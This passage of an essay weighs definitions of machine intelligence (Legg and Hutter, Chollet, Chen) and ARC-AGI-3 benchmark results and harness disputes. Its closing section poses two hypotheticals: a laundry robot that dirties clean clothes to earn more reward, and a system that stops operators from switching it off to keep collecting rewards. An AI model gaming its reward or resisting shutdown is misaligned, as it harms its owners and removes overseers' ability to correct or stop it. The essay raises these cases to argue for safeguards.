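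How much quick learning should count is a separate question. One of their agents immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails 900 to 936. In the formula, how much quick learning counts depends on the environments, since each one fixes how much reward is available early and how much later.

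Chollet's view is therefore only partly opposed to theirs, but it changes what we should test. A high score on familiar tasks might reflect only practice. To find out whether a machine can learn, researchers need to give it tasks it could not have practised and measure how much experience it uses.

### Goals from outside, and the critique of 2026

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from the environment, so the agent never has to decide what is worth doing. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that this leaves out the beginning of intelligence, since someone has to identify a problem before anyone can solve it. They add that giving the agent a universal goal that included all others would not help, because anything it did for some of those goals would damage others.

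Legg and Hutter acknowledge part of this. They write that, strictly speaking, the universe does not give out rewards, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that evaluates the state of the environment. They keep rewards outside the agent's control because the perfect agent could otherwise give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

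Weinbaum and Veitas are right that forming goals is a different ability from achieving them. Biologists need both, to find a question worth years of work and to answer it. But someone can be poor at one and excellent at the other. Even if machines could never find a worthwhile question, they might still answer our questions better than we do.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (January 2026) criticises the breadth of Legg and Hutter's definition, which he treats as defining intelligence as a form of adaptation to the environment. He objects that viruses can infect several species and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive freezing and high pressure, yet we credit them with little or no intelligence. He also argues that the definition neglects planning, because it judges how an agent copes with the environment it is already in. No one can test an agent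 in every environment, so any actual test will favour some abilities over others.

The objection about planning does not apply to the formula, which counts future rewards as well as present ones, so the agent that plans ahead and climbs the slide scores higher than the one that rests. The tardigrade is also a weak counterexample. It survives many conditions but could not learn to guess coin tosses or climb a slide for a reward, so its score would be very low. The objection about testing is sound, and Legg and Hutter concede it. They suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments, but somebody has to choose how to draw the sample.

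Chen rejects Chollet's definition too. He argues that it implies intelligence declines with age, because children learn some things faster than adults. He also points out that one student may learn faster at the start and another near the end. The second objection is stronger, because it shows how hard it is to measure intelligence with a single number. The first is weaker because adults learn many things faster than children, such as the rules of a complicated board game. Chen instead proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

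### Three different disputes

Chen borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought it made little sense to ask whether such a definition is right or wrong. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which people once used for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one because it was more useful to them. Although they had learned a lot about whales, choosing a new meaning was not itself a discovery about whales.

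Part of the disagreement about intelligence is only about the word, so no test result could settle it. Abraham accepts that computers solve problems that people cannot. He mentions the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, and which mathematicians first proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. He could agree with Legg and Hutter on everything a machine will ever do and still disagree with them about whether to call it intelligent.

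Another dispute is about what explains general competence. Descartes called reason a universal instrument because he thought nothing else could cope with every kind of situation. Someone who follows him may say that people can handle unfamiliar problems because they grasp concepts and choose freely, and that a machine without these capacities will eventually fail where people succeed. This claim implies a limit on what machines can do. If machines exceed that limit, the claim is false, whatever we call them.

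People may also be arguing about what deserves esteem. A crane lifts more than any weightlifter, but nobody admires it for that, because it made no effort and overcame no temptation to stop. Abraham similarly does not consider sheep moral, even though they harm no one, because they have not chosen to be harmless. Someone may likewise refuse to admire a machine for a proof and credit the people who built it, without implying anything about how good its next proof will be.

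Only the dispute about competence gives us a reason to expect machines to be less capable than people, but it is easily confused with the others. A lawyer might read that language models are not "really" intelligent and conclude that none will ever do her job. That doesn't follow if the writer meant only that the word "intelligent" does not apply to machines, or that a machine deserves no admiration.

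### A game without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a good test of the claim about competence, because its designers wanted tasks that were "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It also partly answers the complaint about given goals. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few kinds of action. Nobody explains what the actions do, which objects the player controls, or what counts as winning.

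The benchmark contains 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public and have 183 levels in total. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reserves the other 110 for its own evaluations and a competition. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in more difficult ways, so a player who has found a rule also has to plan with it.

The score follows Chollet's idea of efficiency. If h is the number of actions that a good human player needed for a level the first time, and a is the number the machine needed, then:

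score for a level = (h / a)²

A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many as the person scores 25%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, caps the score for each level at 115%. Only moves in the game count, so the machine can calculate for any length of time between them.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 games, though not every person necessarily solved every game. It also reports that the best language model at the launch in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

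Anyone who believed in a ceiling could have pointed to these scores. Six months later they would have been much less use. The scores in the middle column of this table come from the foundation's standard setup:

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (at the March launch) | 0.37% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
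| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and later coverage. Both figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking what had happened.

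### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. It can contain a lot of human ingenuity. In tests with Duke University at the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The foundation ranks models without such help because it wants to measure the model, not the people who prepared it.

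OpenAI complained in July that the official harness put its model at a disadvantage. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two general settings of OpenAI's software. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had lost its reasoning after every action. With the two settings, it scored 38.3%, almost five times the official 7.8%. OpenAI reports only a threefold gain, so it probably started from a different figure.

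Chollet replied, in an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that settings are fair if they are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark, which rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about it. He accepted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons harder, but thought this tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

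This seems a sensible place to draw the line. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a model without that memory is tested under a handicap that no human player had. At the same maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with notes it chose to carry forward and 98.6% when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning. The 62.7% score is better for measuring progress since March, but 98.6% may be closer to what the model can do.

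### Whether the ceiling survives

Possible training on similar puzzles is a more serious reason for caution than the harness. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on such puzzles. The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 score with its results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 showed a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8, and it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still. Some of the rise since March may therefore reflect skill gained from training data, which was Chollet's original complaint.

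But training on similar games can't explain everything, since the games in the official evaluation are not public and a player still has to find out how each one works. People also come to the games with years of experience with puzzles and screens. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. If so, the low scores in March were weak evidence that language models could not plan.

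Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game if it played all 55 in the set. Astra had also learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The benchmark measures only one kind of efficiency, and a follower of Chollet could reasonably say that people still learn more from less. That objection would concern cost and experience, however, and would not identify a problem that machines cannot solve.

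Either discovering hidden rules and goals in an unfamiliar game requires concepts and free choice, in which case Astra is evidence that a machine can have them, or this kind of competence has another explanation. Either way, machines have done something that the ceiling was supposed to rule out. Defenders of the ceiling can reply that it applies to harder tasks. The games are small and tidy, and their designers chose the goals that players have to discover, so machines may still fail at problems where nobody has fixed what success would be. But if defenders move the ceiling each time a machine reaches it, their claim predicts nothing, so they should name the task in advance.

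### What follows for performance and harm

Suppose the argument against machine agency succeeds, and no machine is an agent in the sense that the woman in Lisbon is. Concluding that machines cannot outperform people would still require the premise that only such agents can do certain things well. This is the claim about competence again, which needs its own evidence and has already failed for chess, for many difficult mathematical problems with known answers, and for most of the levels that Astra played.

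The formula contains no term for understanding or for the ability to do otherwise, so anyone who thinks a high score requires these capacities has to show that policies without them always do badly in some environments. Free choice is a poor candidate, because for any policy with random or undetermined choices, some deterministic policy does at least as well in environments that respond only to actions.

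Things that differ in kind can also be measured on the same scale. A person and a suitcase can both weigh 60 kilograms, although only the person is alive. As a measure of what a system can achieve, Legg and Hutter's definition is compatible with premise 4, that people differ in kind from machines. It would be mistaken as an account of everything valuable in the human mind.

The argument is also compatible with machines being harmful, because harm depends on a system's effects. A virus has no concepts and makes no choices, but it can kill people in many different environments. If the booking system misreads a request and spends its user's savings on a hundred tickets to Oslo, the user loses the money whether the system acted or something merely happened inside it.

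Goal-directed systems can also do harm in ways that viruses and avalanches cannot. Chen imagines a robot trained to wash clothes with a reward for every dirty item it cleans. It might then make clean clothes dirty so that it could wash them again. The robot could do this without wanting anything in the full human sense, as long as its policy collects a lot of reward and the rewards don't match what its owner intended.

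A machine may prevent people from switching it off even if it doesn't fear death or value its own freedom. Suppose an operator can switch off a system that is still collecting rewards, and the system has some way to prevent this. If being switched off ends the rewards and preventing it carries no penalty, a policy that prevents it scores higher than one that allows it. A more capable system is more likely to find such a policy, so greater capability makes the problem worse, whatever the system lacks as an agent.

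Most precautions, such as limiting what a system can spend or reach, are needed against accidents as much as against malice. We would therefore still need them if a machine without free choice cannot be malicious, which may be true and would affect whom we blame. If critics are right that a machine cannot grasp a reason and decide to act on it, we also lose a safeguard we often rely on with people, who sometimes stop when we ask them to think about what they are doing.
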